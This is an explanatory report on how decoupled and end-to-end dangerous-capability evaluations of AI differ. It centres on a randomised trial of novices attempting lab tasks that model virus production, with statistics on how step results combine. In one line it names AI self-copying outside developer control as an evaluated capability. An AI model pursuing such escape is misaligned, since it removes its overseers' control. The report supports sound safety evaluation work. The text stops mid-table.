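# Decoupled and End-to-End Tasks in Dangerous-Capability Evaluation

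## What the evaluations measure and how a task can be split

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system could cause serious harm, either by acting on its own or by helping a person who intends harm. The capabilities tested include attacking computer networks, developing biological and chemical weapons, and self-copying that lets the system keep running outside its developer's control. Causing such harm usually requires a long workflow, in which a person or a machine has to get many different steps right. An end-to-end evaluation tests the whole workflow in one attempt, while a decoupled evaluation splits it into steps and scores each one separately. The two designs can lead evaluators to different conclusions about the same AI system.

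*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) is an early account of what these evaluations are for. It distinguishes what a model can do from its propensity to do it harmfully. A capability evaluation measures only the first, on the assumption that someone, or the model itself, will try to cause harm. The paper lists nine dangerous capabilities, including cyber-offence, weapons acquisition and long-horizon planning, which it describes as making plans with many interdependent steps and adapting them when something unexpected happens. Shevlane and colleagues expected the riskiest scenarios to combine several capabilities, and noted that a user, or people the user hires, can sometimes supply one that the model lacks. A test of a single capability therefore leaves much of the risk unmeasured.

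Developers test their own models and give outside researchers and independent auditors access to do so. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute also test models. Shevlane and colleagues wanted the results to inform four decisions: whether to start or continue training a model, whether to release it and with what guardrails, what to tell outsiders about it, and how strongly to protect it against theft. The results have most visibly affected decisions about release. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Anthropic, for instance, released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections without definitive evidence that the model had crossed the relevant threshold. To justify omitting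 such protections, a model's failure on a test would have to be strong evidence that it lacks the capability, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) holds that current tests in general cannot yet rule out a harmful capability.

Dangerous-capability evaluations take several forms. In a benchmark, the evaluator scores a model's answers to a fixed set of problems. In red-teaming, testers try to get the model to behave harmfully. A cyber range is a simulated network where an AI agent, a model with tools that let it act over many turns, can safely attempt an attack on its own. Of these, only a randomised controlled trial measures what AI adds to a person's performance, because the evaluator randomly assigns people to work with or without AI and compares their results.

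### Uplift and the absolute chance of success

That addition is usually called uplift, the gain in performance from using an AI system, compared with a group that does not have it. The comparison group can normally use the internet, so uplift is the gain over what people can do with web searches and videos. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) objects to the word because it presupposes an improvement, when access to AI may also leave performance unchanged or make it worse. It prefers "treatment effect". The objection is fair, but "uplift" remains the common term, and a study can still find uplift of zero or less.

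The kind of performance measured also matters. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) uses "real uplift" only for gains in hands-on work, as distinct from the knowledge-based uplift seen when people write plans. The comparison group can also be exposed to AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, warns that search engines now have AI built in and that participants may use commercial AI tools after hours. If the AI they use helps, the gap between the groups narrows and the study understates uplift.

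Uplift is the gain in the chance of success that comes from AI, which is different from the absolute chance of success. A rise from 1% to 2% doubles the chance but still leaves almost everyone failing, while a rise from 60% to 75% is a modest relative gain for people who were already likely to succeed. Estimating the danger from a given group requires the absolute chance, and working out how much of that danger comes from AI requires the gain. According to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, the novice baseline in laboratory work was "previously a major point of disagreement", so even a well-measured gain would have been hard to interpret. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), states and similarly resourced groups may receive less relative uplift because they start from a high baseline, but a small improvement for them could matter more in absolute terms.

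Splitting a workflow can move these two quantities in different directions. Suppose a workflow has two steps and AI helps only with the first, which 20% of people pass without AI and 40% pass with it. In both groups, half of those who pass step one then pass step two, so 10% complete the whole workflow without AI and 20% with it. If an evaluator tests step two alone and gives everyone a good result from step one, half of each group passes. The measured chance of success is then much higher than for the whole workflow, and the measured uplift is zero. A test of step one alone correctly shows that AI doubles the success rate, but it gives a gain of 20 percentage points, while the gain over the whole workflow is 10.

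### Ratios and intervals

Trials often report uplift as a risk ratio, which is the success rate with AI divided by the success rate without it. (The term comes from medicine, where the outcome is usually bad.) If 6 of 20 people succeed with AI and 3 of 20 succeed without it, the rates are 30% and 15%, so the risk ratio is 2. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio below 1 means the AI group did worse.

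With so few people, chance can easily produce a ratio of 2. One more success in the group without AI would have lowered the ratio to 1.5. Researchers therefore report a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of cases if the study were repeated many times. For 6 of 20 against 3 of 20, the usual approximation gives an interval of about 0.6 to 6.9, so the data are compatible with AI somewhat lowering the success rate and with AI raising it nearly sevenfold. With ten times as many people and the same success rates, the interval would narrow to about 1.4 to 3.0. An interval that includes 1 doesn't prove that AI has no effect, because it may also include large effects.

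The number of successes matters as much as the number of people. Two successes in 20 against one in 20 also give a ratio of 2, but the confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 20, which gives almost no information. A floor effect occurs when success is so rare in every group that differences between groups disappear. Long workflows are prone to it because so few people finish them.

A 95% credible interval is a range that contains the true value with 95% probability, given the data, the statistical model and the researcher's stated starting assumption about which values are plausible. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial for the research group Active Site that estimated a risk ratio of 1.42 for a typical laboratory task, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The analysis also gave an 85.5% probability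 that the ratio exceeds 1, which a confidence interval cannot provide.

### Five choices in splitting a workflow

"Decoupled" and "end-to-end" name the two ends of a scale, and five separate choices by the evaluator determine where a task falls on it. A test of whether a beginner can make an iced layer cake illustrates all five. In the end-to-end version, the beginner gets a kitchen, raw ingredients and one afternoon to produce the cake. In the decoupled version, the test has four stations, one each for mixing batter, baking, making icing and assembling the cake. The baking station has a tin of good batter ready, and the assembly station has sound, cool layers and a bowl of icing.

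The tin of batter is a reference input, a known-good intermediate product that replaces the beginner's own. The choice of who supplies the inputs has the most obvious effect. Good batter lets the oven station test baking alone, since bad mixing cannot be the cause of a burnt cake. It also makes the station easier than the same stage at home, where the batter might be too thin and the baker would have to notice. But receiving the batter can also make the station harder, because a baker who did not mix it does not know what went into it.

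The two kinds of task also differ in who plans the steps. Four labelled stations show the beginner that there are four stages and what they are. In the kitchen, nobody tells the beginner that the layers must cool before they are iced. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction between tests in which the AI system defines the intermediate steps and tests in which a person dictates them. Planning and ordering the steps are part of what evaluators call integration, which also includes joining the steps and tracing a late fault to its early cause. Fixed stations remove much of this work, but they also rule out other routes. A beginner who cannot mix batter might buy ready-made layers if free to choose.

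Whether an error carries forward depends on how the task is split. A beginner who forgets the baking powder loses marks at the mixing station, then gets a tin of good batter at the next. In the kitchen, the same mistake produces a flat cake an hour later, and the beginner has to work out whether the batter or the oven was to blame, with time for perhaps one more try. Some errors matter less by the end of the full task. Icing hides a cracked top, so a layer that would fail a strict judge at the oven can still end up in a good cake. As a compromise between separate stations and the full kitchen task, the evaluator can set a gate, a rule that nobody starts a station before passing the previous one. An early failure then affects the rest of the task, but a result that only just passed does no damage later if the next station provides a reference input.

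The stations and the kitchen also differ in how time and materials are divided. If each station has its own clock and its own eggs, ruining three batches of batter does not reduce the time or eggs available for the icing. In the kitchen, where both are shared, those failures may use up the eggs and the afternoon. Sharing can also help, because a beginner who mixes quickly can use the saved minutes for the icing, which separate clocks do not allow.

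The last choice is how to score the test, which is easy to confuse with how to run it. A judge can watch one continuous attempt at the cake and award points for milestones, such as a batter of the right thickness, before recording whether there was a cake at the end. An evaluator can also test the four stations separately and count everyone who passed all of them as having "completed the workflow", although none of them has baked a layer from their own batter. A reader who does not know that the batter was supplied would think they had made a cake from start to finish.

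Because the choices are independent, real evaluations mix them. In the Active Site trial, Hong and colleagues supplied some inputs, put gates before some tasks and let participants divide their own time among them. Most cyber ranges are much closer to end-to-end. Calling a study "decoupled" only partly describes it, and a reader needs all five settings to know what its participants did not have to do.

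Researchers disagree about what such a study shows about the full workflow. Bengio and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether evaluations of chemical and biological risk under- or overestimate that risk, because they generally assess individual tools, while a real workflow might involve several AI systems. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) treats the chance of completing a harmful process as bounded by its most difficult stage, so large gains on the earlier, informational stages may change little. On this view, high scores on individual steps overstate the danger. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) accepts that a strong score on reasoning does not establish that a system can plan or execute, but adds that several moderate abilities may become effective when a suitable workflow combines them. In that case, unimpressive step scores would understate the danger. It is also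 unclear how to combine the scores. *FUSE* (2026) criticizes existing evaluations for often reporting capabilities as independent measurements that do not combine into one profile.

A developer that relies on step scores will restrict a model more than necessary if the scores overstate the danger, and may release it with too little protection if they understate it. Anyone using a decoupled evaluation therefore needs to know whether success or failure on the steps predicts success or failure on the workflow and, when it doesn't, whether the step scores overstate or understate the danger.

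## A laboratory workflow split into five tasks

In a large randomised trial in the summer of 2025, Hong and colleagues gave 153 novices eight weeks to work through five laboratory tasks that together model reverse genetics, the production of a virus from its known genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading AI models of the time. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks and on almost all of the smaller steps within them, but it did no better on the workflow as a whole. Only nine people completed the three core tasks, four with AI and five without.

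Participants first had to practise micropipetting (measuring out very small volumes of liquid). The three core tasks were cell culture (keeping human cells alive through several rounds of growth), molecular cloning (joining pieces of DNA into small rings called plasmids) and virus production (getting human cells to make virus particles). The fifth task was RNA quantification (measuring how much of a particular genetic molecule a sample contained). The virus was harmless and cannot replicate on its own. According to *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary of the trial by the research group Active Site, it is also generally simpler to build than influenza.

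Four in five of these novices were undergraduates and about half studied a biological subject, so they did not represent the general public. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions, 156 hours in all, and worked alone without technical advice from staff. Before the random assignment, everyone took a four-hour course in using AI models so that both groups started from a similar level. The internet group could search, watch videos and read forums, but could not post questions, and the study's network blocked AI tools. Four of the 76 people in that group admitted to using AI once or occasionally, but excluding them did not change the conclusions.

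The AI group could switch freely among models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The developers' safety classifiers, which stop a model from answering dangerous requests, were off. At the start, the models included OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the end and Claude Opus 4.1 only in the final week, so the results mostly reflect models from the first half of 2025.

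### What participants had to do for themselves

The evaluators supplied inputs so that the tasks did not depend on each other's results. Virus production requires plasmids, and everyone received finished ones instead of using those they had assembled in the cloning task. A person who had failed at cloning could therefore still attempt virus production with good materials. RNA quantification used a supplied sample unrelated to the virus. Hong and colleagues deliberately made the tasks discontinuous as part of the trial's safety rules.

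The cloning task was also simpler than cloning in a real project. Participants received seventeen ready-made pieces of DNA and the sequences of two target plasmids, and had to work out which pieces to join and how. The laboratory was fully equipped and stocked, so participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a workspace.

Within each task, participants got much less help. They had a goal, such as keeping cells healthy through three rounds of growth, but no protocol and no definitions of terms. Nobody taught them how to use the equipment, and they picked their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The evaluators had done the planning between tasks but left nearly all the planning within them to the participants. Errors also carried forward only within a task. A person who chose the wrong pieces of DNA carried that mistake through the rest of the cloning task,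 but not into virus production. Each task was therefore rather like a short end-to-end test, but the trial did not test joining one task to the next.

Participants had to pass micropipetting before starting cell culture or cloning, and had to succeed at cell culture before attempting virus production. So few passed micropipetting at first that the team relaxed the standard on the second day, and anyone still failing after ten days could move on anyway. For logistical reasons, RNA quantification was not available until session 23. Otherwise, participants could work on several tasks at once, try each as often as they liked and divide their time as they chose, much as in a full attempt at the workflow.

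Staff judged each sample against a fixed standard without knowing which group it came from. To "complete the workflow", a participant had to pass cell culture, cloning and virus production, on any attempt during the eight weeks. These were separate tests, and nobody carried a single product from the first task to the last. Hong and colleagues list this as a limitation, noting that people carried out the separate steps but "did not integrate them into an end-to-end workflow". They add that the results cannot show that novices could set up a working laboratory, or carry out a complete project, without more expertise or resources. Active Site's summary is easier to misread because it uses "end-to-end" to mean success on all three core tasks.

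### The result for the three core tasks

Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The risk ratio is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). These figures count the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions as failures, but leaving them out hardly changes the ratio. With one more success in the AI group, the ratio would have been almost exactly 1, and with two more, about 1.2.

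The difference in percentage points is more informative. The AI group's success rate was 1.4 points lower, with an interval from 9.9 points lower to 6.9 points higher. The forecast had been for a higher success rate with AI. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. Hong and colleagues give the predicted success rates as 12% with the internet alone and 27% with AI.

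A gain of 15 points lies far outside the interval, so the trial is strong evidence against a gain that large under these conditions. But the forecast also implies a risk ratio of 2.25, which lies inside the interval for the ratio. Both groups did so much worse than expected that AI could have doubled the success rate and still added fewer than seven points. The trial therefore makes it unlikely that mid-2025 models enabled many novices to pass all three tasks. It does not show whether the models made success, which was rare, somewhat rarer or twice as common. In a post for METR, a co-author of the trial writes that the result led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat, which seems reasonable given the absolute figures.

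### The results for separate tasks

The AI group had the higher success rate on every task except cloning. All of the intervals include 1.

| | AI group | Internet group | Risk ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 82% | 78% | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
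| RNA quantification | 10% | 7% | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |

Active Site explains the contrast between the last row and the others by saying that the core sequence is rarely completed because it requires success on all three tasks, while success rates on single tasks are closer to 50%, which makes differences easier to detect. That is true of cell culture, but cloning, virus production and RNA quantification all had success rates below 20%, and their intervals are nearly as uninformative as the core sequence's. Cloning also directly limited the main result, since nobody could complete the core tasks without it, and only 12 people in the AI group and 14 in the internet group succeeded at it.

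Cell culture provides the best evidence of uplift on any one task. Among the 128 people who met the attendance requirement, 80% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 62.5% of the internet group, a ratio of 1.28 with an interval of 1.02 to 1.63. Similar numbers had left each group, so uneven dropout is not an obvious explanation for the difference. Still, the interval only just excludes 1, and the team tested several tasks without correcting for the number of comparisons, which raises the chance that one would look significant by luck. An effect of exactly zero seems unlikely, but its size is uncertain.

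The AI group's higher success rate on virus production may be partly due to the gate. The percentages correspond to 53 people in the AI group who passed cell culture and 42 in the internet group. If only they could attempt virus production, the 14 and 9 people who succeeded at it make up 26% and 21% of those eligible, a ratio of about 1.2 instead of 1.54. More of the AI group passed the gate, and they passed it sooner, so they had more chances to produce the virus even if AI didn't help them with that task. This comparison is also imperfect, because the people who passed cell culture are no longer a random selection. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that they can't isolate the effect of AI on any single task because of the gates, the staggered opening dates and the freedom to choose tasks.

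Because the results were sparse, the team combined all five tasks in one Bayesian model. The model assumes that the effects of AI on different tasks are related, so the many successes in cell culture inform the estimates for tasks with few. It also allows for some participants being more skilled than others on every task. The estimated risk ratio for the core tasks is 1.32, with a 95% credible interval of 0.69 to 2.35 and a 78% probability that the ratio exceeds 1.

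Hong and colleagues introduce this analysis as an estimate of "average" improvement, but they report 1.32 as the estimate for completing all three core tasks, not as an average over them. The trial's other pooled estimate, 1.42, is for a typical single task. The estimate of 1.32 and the observed ratio of 0.79 therefore describe the same outcome. They differ because the model also uses results from tasks where the AI group did better. Pooling tasks this way is reasonable if AI helps about equally with each, but the chat logs suggest that it helped much more with cell culture than with cloning. The team also adopted the model only after low completion rates had weakened the planned comparison. The model's estimate is better evidence against a very large effect than for a small one.

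### Speed and partial progress

AI made the clearest difference to how quickly people succeeded at cell culture. Half of the AI group had succeeded by day 31, and half of the internet group by day 45. The AI group's average time to success was about six days shorter, counting people who never succeeded as taking the whole study period. Cell culture took a median of three attempts with AI and four without, and micropipetting took five with AI and eight without. The team found no significant difference in speed for cloning, virus production, RNA quantification or the core tasks as a whole. Since participants worked on several tasks at once, these times reflect general progress through the workflow more than speed at a particular task.

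Each task also had a milestone for partial success. More of the AI group reached it in cell culture (75% versus 65%), cloning (29% versus 24%) and RNA quantification (18% versus 9%), but none of these differences was statistically significant. In virus production, 13% of each group reached the milestone.

The virus production milestone is an odd measure of partial progress, because more of the AI group passed the full task (18%) than reached the milestone. A milestone can only show how far someone got if people normally have to pass it to finish. This one measured how many cells had taken up the supplied DNA, while final success depended on how much virus those cells made. After the trial, but before learning which results belonged to which group, the team also cut the amount of virus required to a fifth of the original target, because it had supplied too little plasmid for that target to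 be realistic.

Hong and colleagues divided the four tasks after micropipetting into 22 steps and recorded how far each participant got. The AI group was ahead at 21 of them, all except the last step of cloning, which was producing both plasmids without errors. In Active Site's summary, the AI group is ahead at 16 of 17 steps. The discrepancy isn't explained in either text. The summary's total probably covers only the core tasks of cell culture, cloning and virus production, which have five, seven and five steps. The two figures then agree, since the AI group was also ahead at all five steps of RNA quantification.

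A lead at 21 of 22 steps is less decisive than it looks, partly because the 22 comparisons are far from independent. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task also counts as having reached the first four, so a group that starts well tends to stay ahead at later steps. Some steps also require very little. The first step in each task is the participant's own report of having started, and the second step in three of the tasks is a request for materials, even if they were the wrong ones.

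In a statistical analysis that accounts for the order of the steps, the team estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI increased the odds of getting further. Together with the faster progress in cell culture, this is fairly good evidence that AI helped novices get started and get further. Hong and colleagues suggest that people who reach later steps may be more likely to finish eventually. That may be true, but the cloning results are a reason not to assume it, since the AI group led at every step until the one that determined success.

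### Where the models helped and where they failed

Participants in the AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, and their chat logs help explain the uneven results. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for procedural work such as cell culture. Cloning required them to analyse DNA sequences and recommend specific pieces and materials, and they often got both wrong. The AI group submitted its first requests for cloning materials sooner than the internet group, but was no quicker to request the correct ones. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* quotes Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, as saying that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

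Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the transcripts and laboratory notebooks to find out where cloning had gone wrong. In the original analysis, 60 people in the AI group had requested materials, 56 of them had requested the correct ones, and only 12 had succeeded at the task. Many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, including the correct ones, and then used the wrong ones. Without that detail, the original results had made it look as though most people knew what to do but lacked the manual skill to do it.

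Rodriguez and colleagues looked instead at what each person had used in the final attempt. They found that 33 of the 60 had chosen the right pieces, and 29 of those had also used a workable method. Only these 29 could have succeeded, so the 12 successes give a rate of 41%, rather than the 21% obtained by dividing by 56. They present 41% as an upper estimate because the people who chose wrongly might also have failed at the bench. Even so, by this count much of the failure came from a decision that people could make at a computer rather than from hands-on work. The step scores could miss this kind of failure, since a participant could pass the step for requesting correct materials without having worked out which ones to use.

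This bears on a dispute about why the trial found so little uplift. Some commentators attributed the result to tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and text conveys badly. Others thought the models were not good enough yet. Participants' reports give the first explanation some support, because both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Yet novices did far better than the team had expected at cell culture, which supposedly depends on tacit knowledge, and many failed at cloning because they made a wrong choice when planning the work. Bad advice was clearly part of the problem, but it is harder to tell how large a part, because the error counts for the AI group do not show how often people would have chosen wrongly without AI.

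Participants may also have used the models poorly. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model diagnose a failed experiment. Over the eight weeks, the AI group became less confident that AI was helping them, while the internet group became more confident that it would have helped them. Heavier users were not significantly more likely to pass cell culture, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a sizeable benefit. According to the post for METR, a trial of this kind measures both what a model can do and how well people use it. More practised users might have got more from the same models.

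### Evidence from newer models

As of early November 2026, no laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models appears to have reported results, and Rodriguez and colleagues still described such studies as yet to come. Active Site has committed to repeating its trial. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants in the cloning task, and that they handle poorly written prompts much better than the older models did. They conclude that a new trial could find greater uplift.

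The trial's figures allow a rough estimate of the effect better advice might have had. If all 60 people who requested cloning materials had used the right pieces and a workable method, and had then succeeded at the same 41% rate as the 29 who chose correctly, about 25 would have passed instead of 12. That would be roughly a third of the AI group, compared with 18% of the internet group. The estimate could be too high, because it assumes that everyone would have matched the bench skills of those 29. It could also be too low, because it leaves out any help that newer models might give with the hands-on work or with getting the other 17 people to request materials.

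Tests without laboratory work cannot settle which of these matters more. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) evaluates the cloning plans that AI models write in response to a single request, but does not measure whether the plans improve results in the laboratory. Its simulator reports only the first error that would block a plan, so a failed plan reveals little about whether the later steps would have worked. Better scores on such a test would show progress on the part of cloning where mid-2025 models gave the worst advice, but only another laboratory trial can show how many more novices would finish the task.

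## How step results combine into the chance of finishing

An evaluator who has tested only separate steps has to calculate the chance of finishing the whole workflow, usually by multiplying the steps' success rates. This gives the right answer if people who pass one step have the same chance as anyone else of passing the next. In practice their chances often differ, and the resulting error can change the conclusion about how much AI helps.

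### The product rule

Suppose 60% of people pass the first step of a workflow and 50% pass the second. If the second step is equally hard for everyone, whether or not they passed the first, then half of the 60% finish, which is 30% of the whole group. For a workflow of n steps with pass rates p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, the same reasoning gives:

P(finish) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Long workflows are therefore hard even when each step is fairly easy. Someone with a 90% chance of completing each step has a 35% chance of completing ten steps in a row. If the chance at each step is 80%, the chance of completing all ten is 11%.

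*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) builds an economic model on this rule. The model is named after the seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In it, a worker's skill is the expected share of a product's maximum value that remains after that worker's task, and expected output is proportional to all the workers' skills multiplied together. Kremer assumes that mistakes are independent and that a firm cannot replace one skilled worker with several mediocre ones.

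Improving one step raises the chance of finishing by more when the other steps are likely to succeed. Suppose AI raises the pass rate on one step of a three-step process from 40% to 50%. For someone with a 30% chance at each of the other two steps, the chance of finishing rises by 0.9 percentage points. For someone with a 90% chance at each, it rises by 8.1 points. In both cases, the chance of finishing is multiplied by 1.25. A small improvement for a well-resourced group can therefore add more danger than the same improvement for a novice.

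Kremer's definition of skill also covers partial damage, such as a worker who always leaves the product with 95% of its value. After ten such workers, the product has about 60% of its value left. An evaluator who starts each step with an undamaged input and passes any step that preserves more than 90% of the value would pass all ten steps and miss the combined loss.

### When success at one step predicts success at the next

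A more general rule holds whether or not the steps are related. It uses conditional pass rates, meaning the rate at each step among people who have passed all the earlier ones:

P(finish) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given steps 1 and 2) × …

Engineers have used this rule for decades to estimate how often human error will defeat a safety system. In *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, Swain and Guttmann (1980) draw a job as a tree that branches at each task into success and failure, then multiply the conditional probabilities along each path. They point out that errors come from putting the wrong probabilities on the branches, not from the multiplication.

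In their example, an operator must reopen two neighbouring valves after maintenance, and either valve is enough for the system to work. The operator has a 1 in 100 chance of forgetting each valve. If the two errors were independent, the chance of forgetting both would be 1 in 10,000. But an operator who forgets one valve is certain to forget the other, so the true chance is 1 in 100, a hundred times higher than the calculation that assumes independence.

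A workflow that requires every step is the opposite case. If the same people tend to pass every step, more people finish than the product rule predicts. Suppose half of a group are able people who pass any step 90% of the time, and the other half pass any step 10% of the time. Each step then has a pass rate of 50%, so the product rule predicts that 12.5% will finish three steps, but 36.5% do, nearly all of them from the able half. Dropouts have a similar effect because someone who leaves early fails all the remaining steps.

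Shared time can produce the opposite pattern. If everyone has time for only one of two tasks, and half choose each and succeed, both tasks have a 50% pass rate but nobody finishes both. The product rule would predict 25%. In the Active Site trial, all the tasks shared the same hours, so persisting with one could leave less time for another. If an evaluator gives each step its own time limit, the steps no longer compete for time, and multiplying their results can overstate the chance of finishing them all within a single limit.

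Swain and Guttmann's method, known as the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), has five levels of dependence between consecutive tasks: zero, low, moderate, high and complete. For someone who has passed the previous step, each level uses a version of the same formula:

P(pass next step, given success at the previous one) = p + d(1 − p)

Here p is the step's ordinary pass rate, and d is 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1 for zero, low, moderate, high or complete dependence. If p is 50%, the pass rate after a success rises to 57% under moderate dependence and 75% under high dependence. The values of d are not universal constants, and *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, by Yang and Park, aims to revise the equations using experiments.

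Analysts have often judged dependence between two actions by the features they share, such as staff or location. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has since developed a model of how failure at one action changes the conditions for later ones. The distinction is useful for split workflows because a reference input prevents a failed step from spoiling the materials for the next, but the same person still brings the same strengths and weaknesses to both.

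### The limits when dependence is unknown

Without any information about dependence, an evaluator can still calculate the highest and lowest possible chance of finishing. It cannot exceed the pass rate of the hardest step, because everyone who finishes must have passed it. It is lowest when different people fail at different steps, so that the failures overlap as little as possible. For n steps:

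p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ − (n − 1) ≤ P(finish) ≤ the lowest pass rate

If the left-hand side is negative, the lower limit is zero. For three steps with 90% pass rates, the chance of finishing lies between 70% and 90%, and the product rule gives 73%. For three steps with 50% pass rates, it could be anywhere from zero to 50%. So even when the dependence between steps is unknown, high step rates narrow the possible range much more than middling rates do.

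Both limits assume that each step has the same pass rate in the full attempt as in its separate test. If a supplied input made a step easier, or lacked information that would have helped, the limits apply only to the set of separate tests.

### How small gains compound

If AI multiplies the pass rate of every step by 1.4, the product rule implies that it multiplies the chance of finishing three steps by about 2.7 (1.4 × 1.4 × 1.4) and the chance of finishing five by about 5.4. This compounding is the main argument that step results understate uplift. A trial may be too small to detect the gain at any one step, yet the gains together could make finishing several times more likely.

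The argument holds only if there is a gain at every step, or at least no loss that offsets the other gains. For example, two ratios of 1.4 and one of 0.85 multiply to about 1.7. The pass rate without AI must also be low enough to leave room for improvement. If 90% of people already pass a step, its ratio cannot exceed 1.11, and a ratio of 1.4 is impossible once the pass rate without AI exceeds 71%.

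Dependence between steps matters too, because the step ratios multiply exactly only when they are ratios of conditional pass rates, meaning the rates among people who passed the earlier steps. A test that gives everyone a fresh start at each step measures ordinary pass rates instead. The table shows the THERP formula applied to a three-step workflow in which AI raises each step's ordinary pass rate from 50% to 70%.

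| Dependence between steps | Finish without AI | Finish with AI | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 12.5% | 34.3% | 2.7 |
| Low | 13.8% | 35.8% | 2.6 |
| Moderate | 16.3% | 38.6% | 2.4 |
| High | 28.1% | 50.6% | 1.8 |
| Complete | 50.0% | 70.0% | 1.4 |

As dependence increases, more people finish in both groups, but the ratio falls. With complete dependence there is no compounding, because anyone who passes the first step passes the rest. The gain stays between 20 and 22.5 percentage points. In this example, an evaluator who ignores positive dependence would overstate the ratio and understate the absolute chance of success, but get the gain in points about right.

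It also matters whom AI helps. In the group where half the people pass any step 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, suppose AI raises the weaker half to 50% at every step and does nothing for the rest. Each step's pass rate again rises from 50% to 70%, a ratio of 1.4. But the share who finish all three steps rises only from 36.5% to 42.7%, a ratio of 1.17, because most of those who finish are in the stronger half, which AI didn't help.

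In that example, AI makes nobody perform worse, yet a gated test could make it look harmful. Among people who passed the first step, 82% pass the second without AI and 76% with it. The AI group does worse because AI helped more of the weaker people pass the first step. A lower success rate at a later step therefore doesn't by itself show that AI gives bad advice there.

The uncertainty in a step estimate compounds along with the estimate. Hong and colleagues estimated a ratio of 1.42 for a typical task, with a credible interval of 0.74–2.62. If that ratio applied independently to three tasks, the combined ratio would be 2.9 and the interval would widen to 0.4–18, which includes both a large reduction in success and a very large increase.

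The trial's statistical model gives an estimate of 1.32 for all three core tasks, with an interval that ends at 2.35, so it does not support the figure of 2.9. That figure comes from multiplying the typical-task estimate by itself, which leaves out the differences between tasks and between participants that the model includes, and differences between participants weaken compounding.

### The trial's planning figures

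Hong and colleagues used the same kind of calculation to decide how many people to recruit. Their pilot simulations assumed that, with the internet alone, 53% of participants would pass cell culture, 58.5% cloning and 42% virus production. If the three tasks were independent, 13.0% would complete the core sequence. The team expected people who did well at cell culture to do well at virus production too, and assumed a correlation of 0.40 between them. (A correlation of 0 means that the two results are unrelated.)

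For two tasks with pass rates p and q and correlation r, the share of people who pass both is:

P(both) = pq + r√[p(1 − p)q(1 − q)]

With pass rates of 53% and 42%, the first term is 22.3% and the correlation adds 9.9 points, for a total of 32.1%. Multiplying that by the 58.5% for cloning gives 18.8%, the figure the team used. Assuming the correlation therefore raised the expected completion rate by almost half without changing any task's pass rate.

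For the AI group, the assumed rates were 58%, 85.5% and 63%. Their product is 31.2%, and the correlation raises it to 39.4%, one percentage point below the paper's 40.4%. The correlation lowers the expected risk ratio from 2.4 to 2.1 but widens the expected gap from about 18 percentage points to 21. Either way, the team planned for a large combined effect from smaller effects on the individual tasks, the largest of which had a risk ratio of 1.5.

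These assumptions don't fit the trial's gate. Participants had to pass cell culture before attempting virus production, so the share of the AI group that produced virus could not exceed the share that passed cell culture. Yet the planning figures for that group are 63% for virus production and 58% for cell culture. Either the 63% refers only to people who had already passed cell culture, or the simulations did not include the gate. In the first case, the 42% for the internet group is also conditional, so the plain product of 13.0% is already correct and the added correlation counts the same dependence twice.

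### The trial's actual results

Active Site explains the low completion rate by saying that the chance of passing all three core tasks is the product of the chances of passing each one. This is true if each chance is conditional on passing the earlier tasks, but multiplying the three published rates gives 2.0% for the AI group and 1.2% for the internet group, well below the actual 5.2% and 6.6%.

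Part of the discrepancy comes from the gate. The published rate for virus production is a share of everyone in the group, and the people it counts had already passed cell culture. Multiplying by the cell culture rate therefore counts that task twice. The correct comparison multiplies only cloning and virus production, which gives 2.8% and 2.2%. In numbers of people, derived from the published percentages and ratios, the results are:

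| | AI group (77) | Internet group (76) |
|---|---|---|
| Passed cloning | 12 | 14 |
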